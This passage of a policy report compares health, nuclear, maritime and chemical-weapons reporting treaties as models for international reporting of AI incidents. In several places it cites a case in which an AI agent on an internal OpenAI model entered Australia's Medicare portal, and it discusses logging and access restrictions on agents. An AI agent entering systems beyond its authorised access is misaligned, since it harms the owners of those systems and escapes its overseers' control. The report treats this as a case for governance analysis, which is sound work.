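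The early numbers fit that account. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records 515 confirmed cases in the DRC and 19 in Uganda 22 days after the declaration. By 16 August the DRC had 5,021. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) quotes WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying that the epidemic "had a big head start". The Congolese health minister, Roger Kamba, defended the response as very rapid and suggested that people stay at home for longer because the early symptoms of this virus are less distinctive. If he is right, a stricter notification deadline would have achieved little, but more laboratories and better-trained local health workers might have helped a good deal.

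The reporting system worked faster when the disease reached Kenya. A patient travelled there from the DRC through Uganda and died on 5 October. WHO learned of the laboratory-confirmed case the same day, according to its October notice, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Kenya and Uganda began tracing contacts. Health workers in Kenya already knew which disease to look for, unlike those at the first clinics in the DRC.

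Prompt notification only starts a response. WHO can declare an emergency and issue recommendations, but these do not bind governments. It last updated its recommendations for this epidemic in late November, calling for better security and faster research (WHO, 2026). By 17 November, there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to the WHO director-general's remarks that day (2026).

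### Bound unless they object

The health regulations bind every WHO member that does not refuse them by a deadline, whereas most treaties bind only the states that formally accept them. WHO's constitution lets its assembly of member states adopt regulations of this kind on certain health matters. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, contrasts this opt-out procedure with the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025, which each state has to ratify.

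The default matters because governments are often slow rather than hostile. As Spilker and Koubi's figures showed, a government is unlikely to ratify a given environmental treaty in any one year. Under the health regulations, a government that does nothing becomes a party. The regulations had 197 parties by December 2025, more than the UN has members. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, still lacks an annex on how states will share dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them. Governments now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

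States cannot simply copy an opt-out rule into an AI treaty, because the rule depends on a power they gave WHO when they founded it. No international organisation has a comparable power over AI incidents.

The rule also works less well when parliaments insist on a vote. In 2022 states shortened the time for refusing future amendments from 18 months to ten. Two years later they adopted the largest revision since 2005, and eleven states refused it: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them said they needed parliamentary approval first, so the shorter deadline, which was meant to speed up the system, probably led some willing states to refuse.

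### The 2024 amendments and who accepted them

The amendments kept the 48-hour and 24-hour limits and the four questions. Their main changes were elsewhere:

- They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely and threatens to overwhelm health systems.
- Each state must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, in addition to its contact point.
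- Fairness between rich and poor countries became a guiding principle, and WHO gained duties to help states obtain vaccines, medicines and tests.
- A new financial mechanism is supposed to help poorer states find money for surveillance and laboratories, although it is not a fund of its own.
- All parties can sit on a new committee that reviews how the regulations are working.

The committee cannot punish anyone. The amended text calls it "facilitative and consultative", although the United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger body. Its first meeting was due to open in Geneva on 31 August 2026. In *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) quote draft terms of reference that describe the committee's work as "collaboration and peer-learning". They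 argue that the draft would weaken governments' control over how the rules are carried out.

Most states accepted the amendments, which are in force for 184 of the 197 parties, according to WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation made after Palestine joined in December 2025. Germany no longer appears among the other 13. It had needed legislation to ratify the amendments, and the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* reports that parliament passed it.

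In July 2026 five EU countries were still not bound by the 2024 amendments, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). Italy, the Czech Republic and Austria had refused these amendments, while the Netherlands and Slovakia had refused both these and the 2022 changes. Austria, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands said they had not finished their domestic procedures in time. Iran and New Zealand had also refused the 2022 changes, so they were on a longer timetable, and the 2024 amendments were due to bind them on 19 September 2026 unless they refused those as well.

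In *United States Rejection of 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025), by contrast, the health secretary and the secretary of state presented the American refusal as keeping a promise to fight for Americans in the international system. The United States left WHO in January 2026, but WHO's presentation still lists it as a party to the earlier version of the regulations, which lets a non-member withdraw with six months' notice.

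The disagreement has continued. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics with 153 states in favour (Arete News, *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen*, 2026). Three states voted against it (Cullinan, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, 2026). They were the United States, Israel and Argentina, which had all refused the 2024 amendments.

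These refusals left the 2005 reporting duty in place. States that reject new institutions, or new language about fairness, can still be bound to report an outbreak within 24 hours. This gives some support for keeping a minimum duty separate from more contested ones, so that a government can refuse the contested duties and still be bound by the minimum.

### Where compliance has failed

SARS was the reason for much of the 2005 International Health Regulations. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong, China, in November 2002. On 10 February 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange disease there. China reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day, almost three months after the first case. The disease eventually infected more than 8,000 people in over two dozen countries and killed 774.

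China had not broken any notification duty, because the regulations of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The old rules also gave WHO little basis for acting on unofficial reports. The four questions and the power to request verification address these gaps.

COVID-19 tested the new rules. WHO learned of the cluster on 31 December 2019, when its staff in China found a public statement about cases of pneumonia on the Wuhan health commission's website. According to WHO's own timeline, it asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020, and they replied on 3 January, reporting 44 patients. The reply took about two days, while the rules allow 24 hours.

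Later delays were a more serious problem. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome in the first days of January, but nobody published it until 11 January. Officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, and WHO declared an emergency ten days later. States must keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information after the first notice, but the only deadline is for replies to WHO's requests, so a government can send the first notice promptly and still withhold the facts that others most need.

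In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's members had requested, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier. It also recommended that WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval, and send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments give WHO neither power.

States have also missed deadlines unrelated to secrecy. The regulations took effect in June 2007 and gave states five years to build the basic capacity to detect, assess and report outbreaks. States could get a two-year extension and, in exceptional cases, two more years.

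In 2012 only about a fifth of states said they had met the standard. By November 2014, 64 said they had, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not told WHO what they intended to do. Seven years after the regulations took effect, two-thirds of the parties had still not said they met the standard. These are states' own assessments, so the number that had actually met it may have been lower.

The regulations provide few ways to check such claims. States must assess themselves every year, but evaluations with outside experts are voluntary, according to the CDC. By April 2022, 115 of these evaluations had taken place. That is a large number for a voluntary process, which suggests that many governments will accept outside review when it may lead to help rather than punishment.

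The gap in capacity resembles the problem Chayes and Chayes describe, in which states are unable to keep their promises. China's delays over COVID-19 are harder to explain by a lack of capacity, since the country had capable laboratories.

### The price of reporting

A government may also delay reporting an outbreak because it expects other countries to close their borders. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries restricted its food exports, and estimates of its losses in trade and tourism exceed 700 million dollars. In 2014 Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the West African countries with Ebola, although WHO had advised against general travel bans.

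South Africa's experience in 2021 is the best-known recent case. On 24 November its scientists reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO, which named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had suspended flights from South Africa and five nearby countries, and the United States soon barred most travellers from eight. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishing the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

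The flight bans may have delayed some infections, but they could not keep the variant in southern Africa. Dutch officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. A country with weaker laboratories might have reported nothing and avoided the bans.

A simple model shows how restrictions affect the decision to report. Suppose a government has found an outbreak and can report it or keep quiet. Let *C* be the loss from the restrictions that follow once others know, *H* the value of the help that comes with reporting, *D* the extra loss if others discover that the government hid the outbreak, and *p* the chance that they discover it.

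value of reporting = *H* − *C*

value of keeping quiet = −*p*(*C* + *D*)

Reporting is at least as good as keeping quiet when

*H* + *pD* ≥ (1 − *p*)*C*

With invented values of *C* = 100, *H* = 10 and *D* = 20, reporting is in a state's interest only if the chance of discovery is at least 75 percent. The table shows how that threshold falls when one of the values changes.

| Change | Chance of discovery at which reporting pays |
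|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Restrictions cost 50 instead of 100 | 57% |
| Being caught costs an extra 60 instead of 20 | 56% |
| Help is worth 40 instead of 10 | 50% |

The model leaves out the harm that a hidden outbreak does at home, which is a strong reason to seek help early. It also treats a government as one decision-maker, when a local official may have more to fear from a superior than the country has to gain from reporting. Even so, it shows that WHO's unofficial sources do more than provide information, because they also make silence less attractive by raising the chance of discovery. That chance may be much lower for AI incidents, since Australia might never have found the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

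The regulations already contain rules meant to limit excessive restrictions. A state that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must send WHO its health reasons within 48 hours of acting, unless WHO recommended the measure. It must also review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot force it to. A state affected by the measure can request talks, and since 2024 the director-general can help arrange them. The affected state can take the dispute to binding arbitration only if the other state agrees.

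Reformers have therefore looked for ways to make reporting pay:

- Some governments proposed an "early action alert" below the level of a full emergency. In theory, a milder alarm would provoke milder reactions. States rejected the idea in the 2024 negotiations.
- Others want quick money for affected countries. The World Bank opened an insurance scheme for pandemics in 2017, but for Ebola it paid out only after at least 20 deaths in a second country. The insurance therefore paid nothing for the DRC's epidemic of 2018 to 2020. For COVID-19 it paid about 196 million dollars in spring 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world.
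- The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement would give states that share dangerous viruses fairer access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that result.

The insurance scheme's trigger was badly chosen, because money that arrives only after an outbreak has crossed a border and killed people there gives a government no reason to report the first cases. Help can also fall short of what a country needs. According to WHO, it and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention asked donors for 518 million dollars in June 2026 to fight the Ebola outbreak, but the appeal did not guarantee that donors would provide the money.

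Developers and their home governments may face similar consequences after an AI incident, such as lawsuits, lost contracts or a foreign ban on a product. Some of these would be justified, because warnings are meant to let others protect themselves. An agreement could still discourage measures that single out whoever reported first, particularly when several developers' systems have the same weakness.

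### The nuclear convention

The nuclear convention also grew out of a failure to warn. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, after Sweden had started asking questions.

Governments then moved unusually fast. Experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, and states adopted the convention on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Only three states had to accept it before it could take effect, and it did so on 27 October, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

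The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such releases in 1985. These had not led Moscow to issue a warning, but they gave the experts a text to build on when governments suddenly wanted a treaty. A political declaration on AI incidents could likewise change little at first but later serve as the basis for a treaty.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* has 136 parties, four of them international organisations. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined as recently as 2025, according to the convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

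The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), is only a few pages long. A state must notify when all of these conditions hold:

1. There is an accident involving a listed type of facility or activity under its control.
2. Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
3. The release has crossed or may cross an international border.
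4. It "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The last condition sets no numerical threshold, so two governments could measure the same release and disagree about whether it is significant. The state that had the accident judges first. If it decides that the condition is met, it must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that the release may affect. It must then promptly send them the available details, including the cause, the quantity released and the weather.

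| | Health regulations | Nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four named diseases, or yes to two of four questions | A release that could matter for the safety of another state |
| Time limit | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
| Unofficial reports | WHO must ask the state to confirm them | No procedure |
| Contact points | Accessible at all times | Available continuously |
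| Binding settlement of disputes | Only for states that accept it | For all states, unless they opt out |

The nuclear convention has the stronger dispute procedure of the two. A state can take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if talks do not settle a dispute within a year. But any party can opt out of this when it joins, as Uzbekistan did in 2025.

The list of facilities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on its ordinary meaning covers a reactor in a submarine. It also includes fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear fuel, and radioactive materials for medicine, industry and research, but it does not mention nuclear weapons. States "may" notify others of accidents outside the main duty, but do not have to.

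This arrangement let the nuclear powers join without a legal duty to report accidents with their weapons. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states said in 1986 that they would report such accidents voluntarily. These pledges have political weight, but no state can take another to court for breaking one. An AI agreement that left out military systems would probably be easier for the United States and China to accept, but it would likewise create no binding duty to report military accidents.

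### Two releases that nobody notified

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced in nuclear reactors. No government had reported an accident. In November, the French nuclear safety institute estimated that the source lay between the Volga river and the Ural mountains. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, denied that any of its plants was the source, but Russia's weather service confirmed unusually high levels in the southern Urals, near Mayak, a plant that reprocesses used nuclear fuel.

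In 2019, scientists from many countries published an analysis of their pooled measurements in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Wind patterns suggested that the ruthenium came from the southern Urals. Almost no other radioactive substances accompanied it, which was evidence against a reactor accident, and its age suggested that it came from fuel removed from a reactor only about two years earlier. The scientists concluded that the ruthenium probably escaped during reprocessing. Mayak was the obvious candidate, but the measurements could not show what mistake had been made there or who had made it.

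It is also unclear whether Russia broke the convention. The levels that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state. Against this, one could argue that the duty applies if a release "could be" significant, and that someone near the source could not have known in advance where the wind would carry it. An international scientific commission set up by a Russian institute met in 2018 without agreeing on a source. Nobody brought a legal case, and Russia never gave notice of an accident.

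On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear specialists. The defence ministry first said radiation was normal. Russia's weather service later reported that radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk had briefly risen to four to 16 times its usual level. Rosatom said the specialists had been working on an isotope power source for a missile engine. American officials linked the explosion to a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

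The weather service also found short-lived radioactive substances in its samples, which many outside experts took as a sign that a reactor had been involved. If so, the device arguably counted as "any nuclear reactor wherever located", even though it was part of a weapon. A duty to report would also have required that the release could be significant for another state's safety. Only tiny traces of radioactive iodine turned up in Norway, and Norwegian authorities could not link them to the explosion.

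The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors, and several recorded the explosion. Two of the network's radiation stations in Russia stopped sending data on 10 August, and two more stopped a few days later. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, a claim that had some basis because the treaty has never entered into force.

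The ruthenium cloud had been harder to hide because it drifted over stations in dozens of countries. In the Nyonoksa case, some of the most useful stations were in Russia, which could stop them from sending data.

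## Duties that private companies carry out: accidents and pollution at sea

The health and nuclear agreements put the duty to report on governments. At sea, the first person to know about a spill is usually the captain of a privately owned ship, who may be thousands of kilometres from the country whose flag it flies. Shipping treaties therefore have governments impose duties on companies and their crews. These treaties are a closer model for AI incidents, because the developer is also often the first to discover one. Nearly every seafaring state has accepted them, but more than a third of the worst accidents between 2010 and 2019 led to no investigation report.

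### From the treaty to the captain

In July 2020 the *Wakashio*, a Japanese-owned cargo ship, ran onto a reef off Mauritius and spilled more than 1,000 tonnes of fuel. The ship was registered in Panama, so Panama was its flag state, the state whose law applies on board. Mauritius, where the oil washed ashore, was the coastal state.

For pollution, the main treaty is the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL. Governments adopted it in 1973 and revised it in 1978, before it took effect, at conferences of what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. More than 160 states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia. The duty to report passes down a chain:

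1. The treaty binds the flag state.
2. The flag state writes the duty into its own law, which binds the ship's owner and its captain, or "master".
3. When something goes wrong, the master reports directly to the nearest coastal state.
4. That state passes the report to the flag state and to any other state that the pollution may affect.

The second step makes the treaty enforceable on board. Under the Isle of Man Ship Registry's *Merchant Shipping (MARPOL Protocol I) Order* (2015), an individual who commits an offence under the reporting rules risks a fine, up to two years in custody, or both. The RMI Maritime Administrator applies the duty to all ships under the flag of the Marshall Islands and expects crews to know the rules. A private American company runs the Marshall Islands registry and so carries out part of the state's role.

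The third step saves time because the warning does not have to pass through the flag state's capital first. Each party must name an office to receive reports and give its details to IMO, which circulates them, so a captain should not have to guess where to send an urgent message. OpenAI apparently had to guess when it wrote to an inbox for security tips.

### What a pollution report contains

The first version of the duty, in the University of Oregon's *Protocol I, Provisions Concerning Reports On Incidents Involving Harmful Substances* (1973), tells the master to report "without delay and to the fullest extent possible". Like the nuclear convention, it gives no number of hours. In the current version, any of four events triggers a report:

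- The ship discharges more oil or harmful liquid than the rules allow, or probably will, for whatever reason. The duty applies even if the crew released the oil to save lives.
- Harmful substances in packages or containers go overboard, or probably will.
- A ship at least 15 metres long suffers damage or a breakdown that affects its safety or makes navigation less safe, such as a fire or a failure of the steering gear.
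- The ship exceeds the permitted amount or rate of discharge during normal operation.

The third trigger covers near misses. A tanker that loses its steering, for example, must report before any oil escapes. This trigger is also easier to apply than a test of what will "probably" happen, because a captain knows whether the steering works. According to Slov-Lex (2025), Slovakia's official legal database, the IMO revised the list in 1996, citing a need for "more precise requirements" on when to report, and the change took effect in 1998.

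The first report can be short. In a notice, the Isle of Man Ship Registry asks for the identity of the ships, the time, place and type of incident, the kind and quantity of the harmful substance, and any help or salvage under way. The master must add details as they become known and answer questions from affected states as fully as possible. If the crew has abandoned ship or its report is incomplete, the owner or operator takes on the duty.

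A master who reports an illegal discharge admits an offence, and so has a strong reason not to report it. Satellite images suggest that many masters keep quiet. An analysis of images from 2014 to 2019, described in an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, traced 90,411 oil slicks to ships. Ian MacDonald, one of the scientists, called them evidence of "persistent and widespread violations". Some of the slicks may have been within the legal limits, but a campaigner quoted in the article found the under-reporting "mind-bending".

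### Investigating the worst accidents

After the emergency, the flag state has to investigate the cause. IMO's *Casualties* quotes the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires an inquiry when an accident on the high seas kills or seriously injures another state's nationals, or seriously damages its ships or the marine environment. IMO's own treaties also require the flag state to send IMO the findings.

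For a long time flag states could easily avoid this duty, because SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, required them to investigate only when they judged that the results might show a need to change the rules. A code that took effect in January 2010 removed much of that discretion by requiring an investigation of every "very serious marine casualty", meaning an accident that involves a death, the total loss of a ship or severe damage to the environment. The investigators look for causes and do not assign blame, which should make witnesses more willing to talk.

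Many of the reports still never arrive. IMO counted 2,029 very serious casualties from 2010 to 2019 and received 1,276 reports, or 63 percent, according to *Casualty reporting falling short of targets* in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List. Only 26 percent of those reports came within a year, so about one accident in six had a report by then. Fewer than half of the accidents had one within three years.

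Lloyd's List found that Indonesia (16), Panama (13) and Hong Kong (11) had the most missing reports for 2017 to 2020. Hong Kong replied that it had met its obligations by filing a summary within six months, and that a full report would follow each investigation. Flag states also cite staff shortages, language barriers and court cases. Panama, which had the duty to investigate the *Wakashio* grounding, said that it could not obtain the ship's data recorder and that police in Mauritius had kept the ship's documents. According to Lloyd's List's *Flag states still failing to submit casualty reports*, the final report was still pending two years after the grounding, and many of the reports that flag states do submit fall short of basic standards.

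Reporting has improved since the newspaper began publishing figures on it. In 2018 it found that flag states had filed only about half of the required reports, and IMO's secretary-general set a target of 80 percent by 2022. The rate rose from 61.5 percent to 73.6 percent in the three years to July 2024 (IMO, 2024). A year later it was 73 percent (ICS, 2025), so progress may have stalled below the target.

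Delay is a separate problem, because other crews cannot learn from an accident report until it is finished. INTERCARGO, an association of cargo-ship owners, found reports for 65 percent of the losses examined in its *Bulk Carrier Casualty Report 2025* (2025), and these took an average of 25.5 months to appear. Air accident investigators are supposed to produce a preliminary report within a month, but the shipping code's only deadline is "as soon as is practicable". Several organisations have proposed fixed deadlines, with a written explanation from any state that misses one. In July 2026 governments were considering a full revision of the code, according to The Nautical Institute's *The IMO's sub-Committee on the Implementation of IMO Instruments* (2026).

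The duty does not cover some disasters. The South Korean ferry *Sewol* sank in April 2014 and more than 300 people died, most of them schoolchildren. SOLAS did not cover the ferry because it sailed only in domestic waters, so IMO did not require a report.

### Two rules for the same tankers

A legal duty on companies can work much better than the investigation record suggests. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) provides the best evidence. It compares two MARPOL rules that applied to the same tankers, in the same years, for the same purpose. An abridged version appears in Simmons and Steinberg's collection *International Law and International Relations* (2007).

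After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker filled some of its tanks with seawater to stay stable and washed out others. The water mixed with roughly 300 tons of oil left in the tanks, and the crew pumped the mixture into the sea. By the 1970s this put about a million tons of oil into the oceans each year, around twice as much as accidents did, according to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*.

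One rule limited how much oil crews could discharge. Within 50 miles of land, they could leave no visible trace. Farther out, they could release at most 60 litres per mile. Over a whole voyage, they could release no more than one fifteen-thousandth of the ship's cargo capacity, or 10 tons for a tanker that carries 150,000. Crews could meet these limits without new equipment by letting the oil and water separate in one tank, draining off the water and loading the next cargo on top of the remaining oil.

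The other rule required equipment on large tankers. Those built before 1980 needed either segregated ballast tanks or a crude oil washing system, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and newer ones needed both. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing uses the cargo itself to clean the cargo tanks during unloading, so most of the residue goes ashore with the oil.

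On cost alone, compliance should have been higher with the discharge limits than with the requirement for segregated tanks. Governments had adopted the limits unanimously, and a cargo owner could save about 15,000 dollars of oil per voyage by following them. Segregated tanks added about 5 million dollars to the price of a tanker and 1,500 dollars to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the tanker's owner. France and Japan, which built many of the ships, had opposed the tank requirement, and one analyst predicted in 1978 that compliance with it would be "negligible".

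Tankers complied with the equipment requirements far more often than with the limits on discharges. Mitchell found that 94 percent of the large tankers built before 1980 had the required equipment by the end of 1991, as did 98 percent of the newer ones. In industry surveys from the 1970s, oil companies' tankers discharged on average three times the permitted total, and independent operators' tankers discharged about thirty times the permitted total.

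The discharge figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the surveys stopped in 1977, a year before the limits took legal effect. For later years, Mitchell relies partly on studies by the US National Academy of Sciences, which assumed that half the fleet was breaking the total limit in 1981 and 15 to 20 percent in 1989. If those assumptions are roughly right, compliance with the limit improved a good deal but remained well below compliance with the equipment rules.

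High compliance could also mean that owners were doing what they wanted anyway, as Downs and colleagues warned. This is partly true of some of the changes. Oil companies cut their discharges in the mid-1970s, before the limits took effect but after oil prices had jumped. Independent operators cut theirs much less, since they usually carried other people's oil and earned nothing by saving it. Crude oil washing also paid for itself, so the treaty was only one reason to adopt it.

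Segregated tanks are the clearest test of the treaty's effect because they cost owners money and brought them no benefit. Owners began installing them when the treaty required it, and an American oil industry analyst told Mitchell that without the requirement there would be none. The United States got the rule adopted by threatening to impose its own, but it probably could not have achieved the same result alone. It accounted for under 20 percent of world oil imports and under 7 percent of registered tankers, so owners could have installed the tanks on just enough ships to serve the American market.

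### Who could see a breach and who could act

Mitchell explains the difference by asking who was in a position to enforce each rule. The answers differ at almost every step.

| | Limits on discharges | Required equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to break the rule (30 years, ten voyages a year) | 300 | 1 |
| Who could see a breach | Patrols at sea; inspectors in oil-exporting ports | Shipbuilders, insurers, certifiers; inspectors in any port |
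| Who could act | Mostly the flag state | Insurers and certifiers; any port state |
| Typical penalty | A fine averaging under 7,000 dollars | No insurance or certificate; detention in port |

A patrol aircraft might spot a slick without being able to tell which ship had made it. Inspectors could catch a breach of the total limit more easily, because a tanker that returned for its next cargo with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its waste oil. But those inspectors worked in oil-exporting countries, which had little interest in the pollution and did not want to drive customers to a neighbouring port. An industry official knew of no prosecution based on the total limit.

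Coastal states wanted to punish offenders but had to refer breaches on the high seas to the flag state, which had little reason to prosecute. Fewer than 15 percent of these referrals led to a fine, and the average fine was at most 7,000 dollars. A captain caught on the high seas could therefore expect to pay at most about 1,050 dollars (0.15 × 7,000). Patrols missed most discharges, so the expected fine for dumping oil was far lower.

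An owner who wanted a tanker without the required equipment would have needed a shipbuilder to build it, a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) to approve it and an insurer to cover it. All three had their own reasons to refuse. If such a ship did sail, any port state that had joined MARPOL could detain it, which would cost the owner several thousand dollars a day. Few states detained ships, and they seldom needed to, because nearly all tankers had the equipment.

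Mitchell accepts that the equipment may have cost more than the pollution it prevented would have, and that the discharge limits would have been more efficient if crews had obeyed them.

Installing equipment also does not ensure that crews use it. Segregated tanks work by design, but crews can bypass the devices that clean the oily water that collects in engine rooms. In 2013 an engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* told British authorities that its crew was pumping oily waste overboard through a hidden pipe. The ship's records were also false, and American investigators could act on this when it called at New York, even though it flew the flag of Bermuda. Its operator pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to pay 40 million dollars.

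### Lax registries and false positions

Flag states are the weakest part of enforcement partly because they compete for ships to register. An owner can register a ship in almost any country that accepts it, and the fees are useful income for a small state. Mitchell notes that a flag state that enforces the rules strictly risks losing ships to a less scrupulous one. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which all accept foreign owners, together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping capacity.

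Not every large registry is lax. After the *Stellar Daisy* sank in 2017 with the loss of 22 crew members, the Marshall Islands published a thorough report within about two years. A good reputation can help a registry attract owners who want few delays in port. The worst problems are among owners who gain nothing from a registry's reputation. Some tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions have used registries that the supposed flag state never authorised.

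Such ships often hide their movements too. SOLAS requires most large ships to broadcast their identity and position by radio, mainly to prevent collisions, but crews can switch the signal off or transmit a false position. In a 2022 paper in *Science Advances*, Heather Welch and colleagues counted more than 55,000 cases between 2017 and 2019 in which fishing vessels seemed to have turned their signals off on purpose. A captain may lawfully do this to avoid pirates, so a gap in the signal does not prove an offence. But the system shares a weakness with Russia's radiation stations, because the monitored party can turn it off.

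### Port inspections, audits and lost containers

Governments have tried to make up for weak enforcement by flag states by giving other states a larger role. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European states agreed that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships entering its ports every year. Some of these countries had voted against the rule on segregated tanks, but all of them checked for the certificate showing that a ship complied with it. In the group's own records, missing or inaccurate certificates fell from 11 percent to 3 percent between 1984 and 1990. The group, which has since grown, also ranks flags by how often inspectors detain their ships. It inspects ships from the worst flags more often, so an owner who picks a lax registry may lose time in port.

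MARPOL also requires its parties to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own, so a state cannot exempt its ships from the rules in parties' ports by staying out of the treaty. Port inspection therefore removes much of the advantage that outsiders have in Barrett's model, which probably helps explain why so many states have joined.

IMO now checks the states themselves. In 2016 it began compulsory audits of all its members, according to MarineLink (2018), to see how fully they carry out their treaty obligations and where they need help. The audits have been slow. IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* covers 82 audits from 2016 to 2022, and IMO has about 175 members. The audits of Indonesia, Panama and Hong Kong, the three with the most missing accident reports, were all delayed during the pandemic. Audits can only recommend changes.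 Still, almost every government in the world has agreed to let outsiders examine its maritime administration, which is more than WHO's members have accepted for their disease surveillance.

The newest reporting duty concerns containers that fall off ships. They can float just below the surface, and World Sailing (2024), sailing's governing body, calls them a serious hazard to navigation. MARPOL already covered containers with harmful contents, but one full of furniture can also sink a yacht. Until recently the best global count came from the World Shipping Council, an industry association, which reported 576 containers lost in 2024.

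Since 1 January 2026, the master of a ship that loses containers must tell nearby ships, the nearest coastal state and the flag state, and the flag state must inform IMO. Governments created these duties by amending SOLAS and adding one paragraph to MARPOL's reporting rules. IMO's *MARPOL Consolidated Edition 2022 Supplement* (2026) reproduces the MARPOL paragraph, which governments adopted in March 2024 and which came into force less than two years later. States can apparently extend a working reporting system quickly.

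### From ships to AI models

In an AI incident, the developer's home state would correspond to the flag state, and the country where the model caused harm would correspond to the coastal state. Under a rule like MARPOL's, OpenAI would have had to send a written report of what it knew to an office Australia had named in advance, and add the rest later. The United States would have had to put this duty into its own law, as some jurisdictions already do for reports to their own authorities. It would then have had to investigate the incident and share the findings.

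Mitchell's comparison suggests that developers would comply with some duties more reliably than others. A ban on agents entering foreign servers resembles the discharge limits, because an agent may have many chances to break it and often only the developer can see when it does. A duty to keep complete logs, or to restrict an agent's internet access during tests, is closer to the equipment rule, because an outsider could check the arrangements before the agent runs. The *Caribbean Princess* case suggests that someone would also have to check that the logging and restrictions stayed on.

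Shipping had a great advantage because classification societies and marine insurers existed long before MARPOL, and the treaty only added some items to their checklists. Cloud companies, insurers and outside evaluators could perhaps do similar work for AI, but no developer yet needs an internationally recognised certificate to operate. However, moving a frontier developer's staff and data centres abroad would be much harder than changing a ship's flag. Host states might still be lenient with a valuable industry, but they have less reason than flag states to fear that it will leave.

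The comparison with shipping is weakest on port inspection, because a model can cause harm in a country without passing through any point where officials could inspect it. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an internal OpenAI model, so Australia could not have kept it out by banning its sale. Australia did have some leverage over OpenAI, which wants Australian customers. A small, poor country would have less, and no foreign country has much leverage over a developer that sells nothing abroad. Models that anyone can download are even harder to control. Port officials can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, but a government that shuts down one copy of a model leaves the others running, often without knowing who operates them.

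## Regular declarations and inspections: chemical weapons

Duties to report outbreaks, radioactive releases and oil spills mostly apply once something has gone wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires yearly reports even on chemical plants that are running normally, and international inspectors visit some of these plants to check. The convention has 193 states parties, according to the WTO, so very different states have accepted regular outside checks on a private industry. Inspectors have been good at confirming governments' declarations but much worse at finding omissions. In both Libya and Syria, hidden weapons turned up only after the government had fallen.

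### What states declare

The convention bans chemical weapons altogether. The ban covers any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry or medicine. A newly invented poison is therefore illegal as a weapon even if it is not on any list. Declarations need a more definite scope, because no official could report every chemical that someone might misuse.

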